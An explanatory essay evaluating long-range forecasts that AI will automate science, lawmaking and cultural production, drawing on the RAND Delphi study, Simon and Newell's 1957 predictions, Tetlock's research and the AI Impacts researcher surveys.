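# How credible are long-range forecasts of AI automating research, lawmaking and cultural production?

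## What the forecasts claim and what would make them credible

Long-range forecasts concern events ten or more years ahead. Between them, several such forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) predict that by about 2050 AI systems will do most or all scientific research, draft most law, and produce much of the world's music, writing and film. Philosophers, engineers, policy bodies and AI researchers have all made claims of this sort, but their claims differ widely.

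The boldest forecast concerns science. *Science in 2050* (2026), an article by the science writer David Adam that *Nature* put online at the end of December 2025, quotes an e-mail from Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*. Bostrom saw "a good likelihood" that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more able than people at nearly all intellectual work, will do all scientific research by 2050. He added that some people might keep science up as a hobby, without contributing anything useful.

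In Sandwalk's *These AI predictions are becoming ridiculous!* (2026), a biochemist attacked *Nature* for printing Bostrom's forecast without criticism, and hoped to live long enough to see AI collecting fossils in Greenland. One reader replied that AI might well do all the science of 2050, but that the rest of life would change too, because machines that had replaced scientists would have replaced people in general. Both responses concern how much the forecast covers. "All" research includes fieldwork, so Bostrom is forecasting robots that work in caves and on volcanoes as well as machines that reason.

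The Nobel Turing Challenge also names 2050, but as a target. Hiroaki Kitano, a biologist who runs Sony AI, launched it in 2016. His *Nobel Turing Challenge* (2021) set the goal of building an "AI Scientist" that researches autonomously and wins a Nobel Prize by 2050. He called the prize a symbolic target and denied implying that AI will make all major discoveries. A target can be worth setting even if it is unlikely to be met, so the date alone doesn't show what Kitano expects. Some people in the field do make forecasts. Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?*, a reprint of a *Nature* report from October 2025, quoted Ross King, a Cambridge researcher who helps to organise the challenge. King was almost certain that AI will become good enough to win, but unsure whether that would take 50 years or 10. Sam Rodriques, who heads the research laboratory FutureHouse, expected a Nobel-worthy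 discovery by 2030 at the latest.

Claims about law are less specific. Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that "AI-made legislation is coming", in a passage that appears in the Berkman Klein Center's *AI Will Write Complex Laws* (2025), but they gave no date. The Law Gazette reported that the Law Society's "Future Worlds 2050" project includes a scenario in which AI has largely replaced the legal profession, but scenarios are planning aids rather than forecasts, and this one is about lawyers, not legislators. The clearest claim about culture comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), which reports a 2016 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers. Their pooled answers gave an even chance that AI could write a bestselling book by 2049.

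### Language models and agents

Much of the current interest rests on language models, which are programs that produce text and that developers train instead of writing their rules by hand. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages of training. In pre-training, developers feed a network of simple connected units billions or trillions of examples. For text, the network predicts what comes next, and after an error an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections to improve later predictions. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers reward the model for answers that people prefer or that a computer can verify, as in mathematics and code. Developers have lately also trained models to write out intermediate steps before they answer, which has helped most in mathematics, coding and science. Related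 models produce images, video and music from a short written request, called a prompt.

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and uses tools such as code, search or laboratory equipment. Developers build one by connecting a model to software that gives it a memory, a web browser or control of a computer. The model plans a step, carries it out through a tool, reads the result and plans again. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds the condition that the agent works with little to no human oversight. The definition is better without that condition, because the amount of oversight is a main point of disagreement among forecasts of automation.

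### What automating a field means

In science, automation in the demanding sense means that an agent chooses a question, runs the experiments and interprets the results. King, in an essay for the University of Cambridge, describes systems that form a hypothesis, devise a test, run it with laboratory robots, interpret the result and start again. He counts about 100 of them worldwide. In law, a system that drafts a bill has automated some of the writing, but the body with the power to pass the bill still has to enact it. In music, a model's ability to make a song doesn't mean that anyone wants to hear it.

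A forecast of automation has to answer three separate questions: whether AI can do a task (capability), whether it can do it for less than a person would cost (cost), and whether institutions will use it for that task (adoption). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) made part of this separation explicit in its 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. It defined high-level machine intelligence as the point at which unaided machines can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers", which covers capability and cost. It told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. The bar for single tasks was lower and left out cost as well as adoption. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it within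 a year, if it chose to.

Claims about capability also need care, because an AI that can do the parts of a job may still be far from able to do the whole job. Scientific American reported that Doug Downey's team at the Allen Institute for AI tested 57 AI agents on scientific tasks. The agents fully completed specific tasks about 70% of the time, but whole projects, from idea to report, only about 1% of the time. As an illustration, a chain of thirteen independent steps that each succeed 70% of the time would succeed about 1% of the time. These 2025 figures are a poor guide to today's models, but the same calculation works for any success rate, and small gains per step can produce large gains over the whole chain.

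King says that AI scientists can work more cheaply than people. Kitano thinks these systems could be expensive to run when experiments are large, and that institutions will monitor them for that reason. Both could be right for different kinds of research. Adoption can trail well behind capability. Kitano cites an analysis of more than 1,600 papers which found that robots already on sale could carry out 86–89% of the papers' experimental protocols, yet he describes the automation that laboratories can buy as fragments of a whole process.

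Automation also comes in stages. AI may assist a person, do the work while a person checks it, work unchecked, or hold the authority to decide. Kitano describes a similar path for science, from a tool to an automated system, then a semi-autonomous one, and finally an autonomous one. The semi-autonomous system receives a question from people and chooses how to investigate it. Even for the autonomous system, he assumes that the people who run it are responsible for the outcome.

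A headline about automated research can be true of one stage of the work and false of another. The robot Eve screened compounds against neglected diseases and picked out TP-470, first developed as a cancer drug, as a candidate against malaria. "Robot finds malaria drug candidate" is a fair description of the screening, but it is false if it means that the robot worked unsupervised from the start, because, as Kitano points out, people had designed both the problem and the procedure in detail.

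In 2023, a Brazilian municipality passed what Schneier on Security's *AI Will Write Complex Laws* calls the first known AI-written law. Sanders and Schneier observe that any legislative assistant can use AI to write legislation without a change in procedure. Handing the vote to AI would require such a change, and even the United Arab Emirates' lawmaking plan, which one scholar quoted by IE University likens to "some sort of co-legislator", leaves open how much authority would move to AI.

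Suppose a producer prompts a model for fifty songs, listens to them all and releases one that becomes a hit. The claim "AI makes a hit" is then true of the composing but false if it means that AI worked unchecked, because the producer chose the song and listeners made it a hit. The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues shows how easily these two meanings are confused. It reports at least an even chance that by 2028 AI will produce a song indistinguishable from a new one by a popular musician. That forecast is only about how the song sounds, so it could come true even if nobody buys such songs.

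### What a credible forecast needs

A credible forecast makes a claim precise enough to settle. Forecasters call this settling "resolution", and a good question states the rule for it in advance. Bostrom's claim has a date but no such rule. A strict reader could say that one palaeontologist making one useful find in 2050 would refute it, while a looser reader might accept the claim despite thousands of them. The Nobel Turing Challenge has a rough rule, since Kitano would count it as practically met once the Nobel committee has reason to worry about confusion over who the recipient is. But only living people, organisations and institutions can win at present, so a machine could do prize-worthy work without being eligible for the prize.

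The forecast should also state a probability, because one reader might take "a good likelihood" to mean 30% and another 80%.

| Claim | Date | Probability | Rule for settling it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI does all research (Bostrom, in Adam) | 2050 | "a good likelihood" | None |
| Autonomous AI makes a Nobel-level discovery (Kitano) | 2050 | None; a target | Possible confusion over the prize's recipient |
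| AI makes a Nobel-worthy discovery (Rodriques, in Scientific American) | 2030 | None | None |
| AI-made legislation (Sanders and Schneier, at the Berkman Klein Center) | None | None | None |
| AI can write a bestselling book (2016 survey, Grace and colleagues) | 2049 | 50% | Partly: sales would show it, but only if someone publishes such a book |

A credible forecast should also use a method with a track record. Grace and colleagues concede that no established method exists for forecasting AI well, and that AI researchers are experts in AI, not in forecasting. Their earlier survey paper raises the concern that political experts in a long-running study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock predicted worse than crude statistical extrapolation. They reply that long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been strikingly regular, even where single breakthroughs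 were not. This is a fair reply for forecasts of capability, but a weaker one for forecasts of adoption, which also depends on the decisions of parliaments and audiences.

Finally, other people must be able to check the assumptions. The 2023 survey at least made its condition explicit by asking respondents to assume that science continues without major negative disruption. GESDA, a Geneva foundation for science and diplomacy, publishes a 25-year outlook called *AI for science*, in which AI becomes the curator of numerous scientific disciplines. The outlook gives no probability or conditions for that outcome, so readers have little to test.

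### Scoring a forecast, and what to do before 2050

Calibration and the Brier score are standard ways to grade forecasts once the outcomes are known. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of the events a well-calibrated forecaster calls 90% likely, about nine in ten happen. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

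- A forecast of 90% on an event that happens scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01.
- A forecast of 90% on an event that does not happen scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81.

Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time, a useful baseline. Forecasters also do best under this score by being honest. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term is due to luck, which no forecaster can remove. The first is zero only when p equals q, so shading the number up or down makes the expected score worse.

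A claim about 2050 cannot be scored this way yet, because there is no outcome to put in the formula. If AI does do all research by then, Bostrom's phrase will score 0.04 if it meant 80% and 0.49 if it meant 30%. Even then, a single score cannot separate skill from luck, so grading forecasters takes many resolved questions, and nobody has those for mid-century.

For now, readers can examine only the method, the assumptions, and any nearer predictions made by the same people or with the same method. Many of the milestones in the 2016 survey fell within ten years, so they could test the respondents. Rodriques's forecast can be tested the same way in 2030. The assumptions behind a claim can also prove right or wrong before its date arrives. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute told Adam that data will be one of the big bottlenecks in medical research, because it depends on perhaps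 many millions of volunteers and will not come quickly. A bottleneck is a step that stays slow or still needs people, and so limits how much the whole process can speed up. Anyone can track whether this one eases.

Some professional futurists doubt that forecasting this far ahead makes sense. Richard Watson, formerly futurist in residence at Imperial College London, told Adam that the field works best 10 to 15 years out. Alex Ayad, who co-founded a foresight company, felt able to describe AI in 2027 or 2028 but was not confident about 2030. Their caution is a reason for wide error bars, but not for favouring a slow forecast over a fast one, since someone who cannot forecast past 2030 cannot rule out either.

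The evidence that does exist comes in several forms, and each bears on a different part of the question:

- The record of past long-range technology forecasts shows how often claims of this reach came true, and whether they tended to be early or late.
- Surveys of AI researchers show what people close to the technology expect, and how far their answers shift with the wording.
- Forecasting panels and platforms that score their answers, some of which also publish median dates for general AI, can show whether a forecaster has been right before, mostly on questions that resolve within a few years.
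- Measured trends show where capability would stand if past growth continued, though not whether it will.
- Economic models show how much a whole process speeds up when AI does most of the steps and a bottleneck remains.
- Observation of laboratories, legislatures and media shows which stage of automation each has reached, and therefore how far it has to go.
- Prices, and the history of how institutions took up earlier technologies, give a sense of the adoption lag, the time between a technology's working and its wide use.

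## How past long-range forecasts of technology turned out

In the 1950s and 1960s, researchers predicted that machines would soon prove theorems, compose music, look up the law and help make it. Enough time has passed to check those predictions, which concern the same fields as the forecasts for 2050.

### Simon and Newell's ten years

In 1957, the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years digital computers would win the world chess championship (unless the rules barred them), discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics would accept as having considerable aesthetic value. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs, or of statements about programs, by then. Simon presented these predictions in a speech to the Operations Research Society of America on 14 November 1957, which he and Newell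 had written together and published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958).

Simon and Newell had little evidence for their forecasts. Simon warned the audience that there were still very few successful programs of this kind. One, which he and Newell had written with J. C. Shaw, found proofs of theorems. Another played a fair game of checkers, and several could play rudimentary chess.

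Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) counts the chess prediction as coming true in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov over six games. That took forty years instead of ten. The theorem prediction arguably took about as long. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. But it is debatable whether the program "discovered" the theorem, since mathematicians had posed the problem, and whether the theorem was important enough.

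It is harder to say when the music prediction came true. Simon told his audience that the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois was already composing in the style of Palestrina, and that a competent judge found the results aesthetically interesting. A lenient grader could therefore say the prediction was fulfilled almost at once. A stricter one might choose 1997, when an audience at the University of Oregon mistook a piece by David Cope's composing program for real Bach, although these listeners were not a panel of critics. The possible dates span forty years because Simon and Newell did not specify how to judge whether the prediction had come true.

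The prediction about psychology has failed. Nearly seventy years later, most psychologists still don't state their theories as computer programs. It was the only one of the four predictions that concerned how a profession would choose to work.

The mathematician Richard Bellman objected to the predictions in a *Letter to the Editor* (1958), which offered forecasters a "Principle of Optimism": "Never make negative predictions." Simon and Newell (1958), in their own *Letter to the Editor*, said he had in effect called their predictions incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist. Bellman was right about the dates, but anyone who concluded in 1967, when the ten years ran out, that computers would never beat the world chess champion would have been more wrong than Simon and Newell.

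### The RAND Delphi study

In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) tried to make such forecasts more systematic. They worked with the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and looked ten to fifty years ahead. Their Delphi method replaces discussion among experts with a series of questionnaires. The experts see only a summary of one another's answers, so an eloquent or eminent member can't sway the others. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of the respondents worked or consulted for RAND.

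Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each went through four rounds, about two months apart. For the technology panels the process ran roughly as follows:

1. The experts listed developments that they thought possible within fifty years.
2. Each expert spread probabilities over future periods for every item on the combined list. From these, the organisers worked out the year by which that expert gave the event a 50% chance. They then took the panel's median and its quartiles, the two years between which the middle half of the answers fell.
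3. The organisers reported the state of opinion to the panel and asked those who disagreed to explain why.
4. They passed on the minority's reasons, reworded some items and asked for new dates.

Opinions usually converged when questions were repeated, with the typical gap between the quartiles shrinking to five-eighths of its original size. But agreement could come from the wording as much as from the facts. The median date for the widespread and accepted use of drugs to change personality fell from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983 over three rounds. The organisers had made the question more precise between rounds, so the panel was partly estimating the date of a different event.

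Something similar happened with machine intelligence. The automation panel first estimated when computing machines would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". Gordon and Helmer then changed the item to a machine that could understand standard IQ tests and score above 150, and the median forecast was 1995. After they explained that "understand" meant only the ability to answer printed questions in English, perhaps with diagrams, the median moved to 1990, with quartiles of 1984 and 2000. The panel agreed fairly closely on this much easier milestone, but even the upper quartile of 2000 proved too early.

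In its text, the report gives exact medians for only some of the automation items, but it lists the items in order of median date, so an item between two dated ones has a median between those dates.

| Automation panel's forecast | Median date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Automated looking up of legal information | Between 1974 and 1979 | Right: the legal database Lexis opened in 1973 |
| Automatic translation with correct grammar | Between 1974 and 1979 | Right in kind, decades late |
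| Automated office work and services displace 25% of the workforce | Between 1974 and 1979 | Wrong by that date |
| Widespread robot services, from refuse collection to housework | Between 1979 and 1990 | Wrong by that date |
| A machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | Wrong by that date |
| Legislating through automated plebiscites | Between 1990 and 2010 | Wrong |
| International agreements use the output of automation to guarantee everyone an economic minimum | 2024 | Wrong by that date |

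Of the two items about law, searching legal texts by computer came about and legislating by automated plebiscite did not. Computer search needed a database and lawyers willing to pay for it, whereas automated plebiscites would have required parliaments to give up power. An earlier questionnaire also listed computer systems that make most legal decisions, but the panel's final forecasts do not include that item.

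Gordon and Helmer also measured how the experts' uncertainty grew for events further in the future. On average, if the median answer was *x* years away, the middle half of the answers ran from about 2*x*/3 to 5*x*/3 years ahead. For an event expected in 2000, that meant roughly 1988 to 2024. The date by which experts were 90% confident an event would happen was typically 1.8 times as far off as the date by which they gave it an even chance. By the same ratio, someone who in 2026 gives an event an even chance of happening by 2050 would be 90% confident of it only by about 2069. These figures describe the experts' beliefs and don't measure their accuracy.

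The authors did not claim that their predictions were reliable. They conceded that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous, that the panels' membership had changed between rounds, and that some experts had answered outside their competence. They argued that these faults affect less systematic uses of expert judgement even more. In *Delphi Assessment* (1974), also published by RAND, Sackman called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and urged researchers to replace it with questionnaires designed by people trained in psychological measurement.

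RAND's own retrospective was more favorable. *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020) lists artificial organs, oral contraception and automated translation among the many predictions that came true. The predictions it lists as misses include the control of gravity, although the science panel's median date for that was 2063. It counts translation as a success without penalizing the panel for the timing, although the report had predicted that translating machines would be helping world communication by 1984.

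### Studies that count hits

In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. In 2002, Richard Albright asked eight experts with experience in industry and universities to rate each forecast independently on a scale from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"), where 2 meant "Okay" and 3 meant "Not Yet". A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, published an evaluation whose author found this method reasonable enough not to regrade the list.

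Albright's judges accepted about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications, but fewer than half in every other field. Since Kahn and Wiener had called every item very likely, that is a strong result for computing but a poor one for everything else. The averaging is a little odd, though, because a forecast could count as a hit even if half the panel thought it hadn't happened. Four ratings of "Bingo" and four of "Not Yet" would have averaged exactly 2, which was enough to count.

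Military forecasts seem to have done better. For *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) had experts use openly published information to assess forecasts from the 1990s about technology in 2020. Average accuracy was 0.76. Forecasts about "informational" technologies were significantly more accurate than those about "physical" ones, which fits Albright's result. Kott and Perconti also found that 89% of the forecasts named lines of research that had materialised or "remain promising". That figure is weak evidence that the technology arrived, because research can still look promising after twenty years without having produced a working weapon, an outcome that would be a "Not Yet" on Albright's scale.

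Carie Mullins worked on a large retrospective of technology forecasts in 2012 and 2013. Open Philanthropy then commissioned her to do a follow-up study of long-range forecasts, which she registered in advance and completed in 2018. She treated every forecast as a claim that an event would first happen in roughly a given year. This lets a grader say that a forecast was nearly right, but it can also distort the forecast's meaning. One forecast from 1977 had American cars averaging 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000. If they had reached 27 in 1985 and stayed there, the forecast would have been right about 2000, but Mullins would have graded it as fifteen years too late. Because of this and other faults, Open Philanthropy warned against drawing major conclusions from the study, though it thought others could usefully regrade her collection by different methods.

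Forecasts of human-level AI are harder to grade. When Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 of them in 2012, most could not yet be checked, so they looked for patterns in the forecasts instead. More than a third of the forecasters had predicted that human-level AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after they were writing, whatever decade that was. Experts' forecasts looked much like those of non-experts, and much like forecasts that had already failed. This is good evidence that expertise in AI had not helped people predict when human-level AI would arrive. The next forecast of 20 years could still be right, even though people have made similar forecasts for decades.

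### Twenty-five years of world politics

Philip Tetlock has come closest to a proper test of long-range judgement, though in politics rather than technology. In research that he began in 1988 and extended in 1997, he asked specialists and generalists for probabilities that he could score later. In his 2005 book on expert judgement, he could report results only for short-term questions of one or two years and longer-term ones of mostly three to five years. The 25-year forecasts came due much later, and *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) analyses them alongside the 5-year and 10-year ones.

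The forecasting questions covered slow-moving matters in which change is rare, to give the forecasters a fair chance. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which states would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would shift. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead on the topics where expertise gave no advantage at short range.

The nuclear result is probably partly due to the fact that weapons programmes take many years and leave signs a specialist can recognise, whereas a border can move after an unplanned coup or collapse. If so, experts' long-range forecasts should be most accurate where the future depends on work already under way. Some parts of AI research, such as building larger computers, fit that description, but conceptual breakthroughs and changes of government don't.

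Rare events also make forecasters look better than they are. If borders change in 5% of cases, someone who knows nothing about any country but answers 5% every time will have an average Brier score of 0.05 × 0.95, or just under 0.05, far below the 0.25 baseline. A long-range score therefore means little without a comparison to the score a simple rule would get on the same questions.

### Why the record settles so little

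Luke Muehlhauser looked for a track record of long-range forecasts that Open Philanthropy could use in its own planning, but was disappointed by what he found. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he gave seven reasons why we can learn so little from past exercises.

The first difficulty in grading these forecasts is vague wording. Several of Muehlhauser's examples are from 1964 and match items in the RAND study. The panel expected a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser points out that this came true in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of users. The forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" for 2000 is no easier to grade, because a chess computer might qualify. By contrast, a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to grade.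 The actual figure was about 370, so the forecast was too high by only about 10 parts per million.

Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast predicted the size of the American population aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources Mullins found to check it against disagreed substantially, and one covered only people aged 15 and over.

A bigger problem is that most long-range forecasters gave no probabilities. Having half of one's predictions come true is an excellent result for a forecaster who gave each of them a 50% chance, but a dreadful one for a forecaster who gave them 90%. It is also usually impossible to tell how hard the questions were, because nobody recorded what a simple extrapolation or a poll of educated people would have predicted at the time.

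Muehlhauser's remaining three reasons are as follows. Forecasters had little incentive to be accurate, since even the organisers of the most prominent studies apparently never checked whether the forecasts came true. Hardly any study was designed to show which methods make forecasts more accurate. The questions also differed from those a grant-maker needs to answer. For example, Tetlock asked which party would hold a legislature two elections later, which is close to a coin toss in a stable democracy, while Open Philanthropy often relies on steady trends continuing.

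None of this shows that long-range forecasting is impossible. Tetlock has often said that experts' accuracy declined toward chance five years out, but when Muehlhauser checked the 2005 figures, the decline was smaller than he had assumed. He also examined the Good Judgment Project, a later tournament in which most forecasts ran only one to six months. About a year before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did no better than chance at picking the likelier side. Superforecasters did much better, and almost as well as they did four months before closing. He thought this was compatible with a fairly slow decline over longer periods, but one year of data is weak evidence for that. How accuracy changes with time also depends on the questions. For example, predicting whether an earthquake will strike by December gets easier each month because less time remains for one to strike.

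Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, judged the record more favourably in a 2022 post on his blog, Cold Takes. He was responding to the claim that even good arguments about the far future deserve no weight because nobody can predict it. He reviewed predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein and found their overall record respectable, with Asimov doing well and Heinlein badly. In 1964, for example, Asimov predicted that people would use telephone screens to study documents and photographs and read passages from books. Karnofsky added that today's forecasts of advanced AI have far more work behind them, including surveys of hundreds of researchers and reports that took thousands of hours.

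The extra work should help, but nobody has shown that it improves forecasts made decades ahead. The RAND study was also painstaking by the standards of its day, and its panel still expected household robots before 1990.

Karnofsky and Muehlhauser disagree less than they seem to. Muehlhauser wanted to know how accurate long-range forecasts are and which methods improve them, but the record of past forecasts is too limited to answer either question. Karnofsky asked only whether that record is bad enough to justify ignoring such forecasts, and it is too limited to establish that as well.

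Strict and lenient graders can also reach opposite verdicts on the same prediction. Bauman counts the RAND panel's prediction of translating machines as correct, but anyone who holds the panel to its date of 1984 would count it as wrong. The results also depend on which forecasters are included. A list of celebrated visionaries who wrote about everything would probably score worse than a list of engineers who wrote about their own field, and an advocate for either side can pick the list that supports their case. A participant in the online discussion *Futurism’s Track Record* sensibly demanded that anyone who studies old predictions choose them systematically.

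### Where the errors fall

Forecasters have been better at predicting what would be invented than when. Computers did beat the chess champion, translate between languages and answer legal queries, but the chess win came thirty years later than predicted and the legal answers slightly earlier. Experts in the 1950s and 1960s were mostly too optimistic about automation, while AI researchers in recent surveys have sometimes placed milestones too late. So no simple correction, such as adding twenty years, would fix a forecast for 2050.

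Forecasts about information have also done better than forecasts about physical things. RAND's science panel expected controlled fusion power by 1986, and the combined forecasts were for a permanent Moon base by 1984 and people on Mars by 2000. None of these happened. If forecasts about information continue to do better, predictions that AI will write proofs, songs or draft statutes should be more reliable than predictions that robots will run every laboratory and field site.

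Forecasts of what people and institutions would do with an invention have the poorest record. RAND's population panel largely agreed about when cheap and simple contraception would be available, but found its acceptance the hardest thing to predict. The panel expected population growth to slow well below its past trend and forecast 5.1 billion people in 2000, but the actual number was about 6.1 billion. It forecast 8 billion for 2100, and Bauman noted that the population was already 7.8 billion in 2020. The panel would have done better to trust the trend for longer, so it would be wrong to conclude that social change always comes more slowly than experts expect.

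Forecasts about law are especially prone to this kind of error because legislatures decide how it changes. A commenter in the same online discussion argued that there is no good way to predict political and legislative change, and that governments could easily have left medicine unregulated and banned the internet. The RAND panel's forecast of automated plebiscites is a milder case. Estonians have been able to vote online in parliamentary elections since 2007, so the basic technology arrived roughly when the panel expected, but parliament still makes the laws.

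## Surveys of AI researchers

The 2016 survey of 352 researchers was the first of four. AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, repeated nearly the same questions in 2022 (738 respondents), 2023 (2,778) and December 2024 (1,580). The answers are the longest record of what people in the field expect, but the forecast dates depend heavily on the wording of the questions.

### How the surveys work

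AI Impacts selects survey participants by their publications rather than their reputation. In 2016 and 2022 it invited authors from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and in 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers wrote to around 20,000 researchers that year, offered to pay them, and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". To keep the survey short, most questions go to a random subset of respondents. In 2023 each person saw four of the 39 tasks, so every task received around 250 estimates.

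Questions about timing come in two forms, and half of the respondents get each:

- Fixed probabilities: in how many years will the chance of the milestone reach 10%, 50% and 90%?
- Fixed years: what is the chance of the milestone within, say, 10, 20 and 50 years?

Either way, a respondent supplies three points that link a year to a probability. Grace and colleagues then fit a gamma curve to the three points. Under this curve, the chance that the milestone arrives within *t* years is

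F(t) = (1 / Γ(k)θᵏ) ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹ e^(−x/θ) dx

where *k* sets the shape of the curve, *θ* stretches it over time, and the factor in front makes the total probability 1. With only two adjustable numbers for three points, the curve usually misses some of them slightly. Every gamma curve also climbs to 100% in the end, so the method has no room for someone who thinks a milestone may never happen.

The last step is to average everyone's curves, year by year. If three people's curves are at 90%, 50% and 10% in 2047, the combined forecast is 50%. Because the method averages probabilities rather than dates, an answer of "5,000 years" lowers the 2047 average barely more than an answer of "500 years".

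The two forms of the question produce different dates, though they should produce the same ones. In 2023, respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, so they weight them equally. Their published date of 2047 is a compromise between about 2040 and about 2057.

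### Two dates for nearly the same event

The 2023 respondents gave high-level machine intelligence, the milestone that covers every task, a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A separate question asked about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast for full automation was 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116, 69 years after the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence.

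This gap is hard to explain. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that beat people at every task can also do every occupation, so the second milestone should arrive no later than the first. Slow adoption can't explain the gap if respondents followed the instructions, because both questions told them to disregard adoption. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether respondents really expected AI to outperform people at everything, including AI research, and then go unused for generations.

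Grace and colleagues call the result surprising and say they don't know the cause, but they suggest several possible explanations. Only the question about tasks asked people to assume that science continues without major disruption. The question about occupations came after respondents had estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated and had named a job they thought would be among the last to go. Thinking through hard cases may have made them more cautious. Some people may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not "tasks", or answered about adoption despite the instruction.

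The assumption about disruption probably explains little of the 69-year gap, because respondents would have to expect a very serious collapse for it to move the even-chance date that far. The possible confusion with adoption matters most for forecasts about 2050. If that confusion caused the gap, the 2116 date is partly a forecast about institutions, made by people whose expertise is in machine learning.

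Alexander offers a simpler explanation in *Through a Glass Darkly*, an article for the magazine *Asterisk*. Many respondents work on things like computer vision or robot arms and may never have thought about human-level AI in these terms, so they make up an answer on the spot, and small changes in wording can change it a lot. The gap between the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers fits this explanation well.

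The answers still have some value, but the 2047 date for tasks is best reported alongside the 2116 date for occupations. Answers about tasks imply a slightly better than even chance of full automation by 2050, while answers about occupations imply a chance between 10% and 50%. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the two and recommends a summary of 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103. That 20% is lower than a plain average of the published forecasts, which would be at least 30% by 2047 (the average of 50% and at least 10%), so how the curves are fitted and combined must also affect the result.

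### How the dates have moved

| Survey | 50% chance: all tasks | 50% chance: all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Some accounts give 2059 for the 2022 survey, which is the figure AI Impacts first published. Small changes to its code and data cleaning later moved the result by a year.

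The dates for 2024 come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey. AI Impacts published the survey results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The answers were already 21 months old by then, so they predate anything AI systems did in 2025 or 2026.

Between 2016 and 2022 the forecast date for all tasks barely moved. It then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months between the second and third surveys, which included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. AI Impacts had also begun inviting authors from more venues, but Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect. Over all four surveys the date moved 19 years earlier, a large change but much smaller than the difference in any one year between asking about tasks and asking about occupations.

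The trend is still more informative than any of the dates. Both dates have moved earlier since 2022, and because the organisers kept the questions almost identical, any bias from the wording should be roughly constant. This doesn't mean that the dates will keep moving at the same rate, or that the newer ones are more accurate.

Researchers gave much earlier dates in a poll that used a looser definition. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers in October 2026 about artificial general intelligence, defined as matching a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. About 22% said it already existed, and another 24% expected it within two years. The sample is small, and the definition leaves out physical work and cost, so these figures don't show that the dates in the larger surveys have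 moved much earlier.

### Books, songs, theorems and papers

The forecast dates for the milestones closest to research and culture have mostly moved earlier too, but the sources calculate them differently. In the table below, the 2016 and 2022 figures come from Alexander, who used median answers. The 2023 figures come from the averaged curves of Grace and colleagues, except those for the bestseller and the top-40 song, which come from Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*.

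| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2046 | 2032 | Before 2030 |
| Compose a song good enough for the US top 40 | 2026 | 2029 | Before 2030 |
| Compose a song indistinguishable from a known artist's | 2026 | 2027 | By 2028 |
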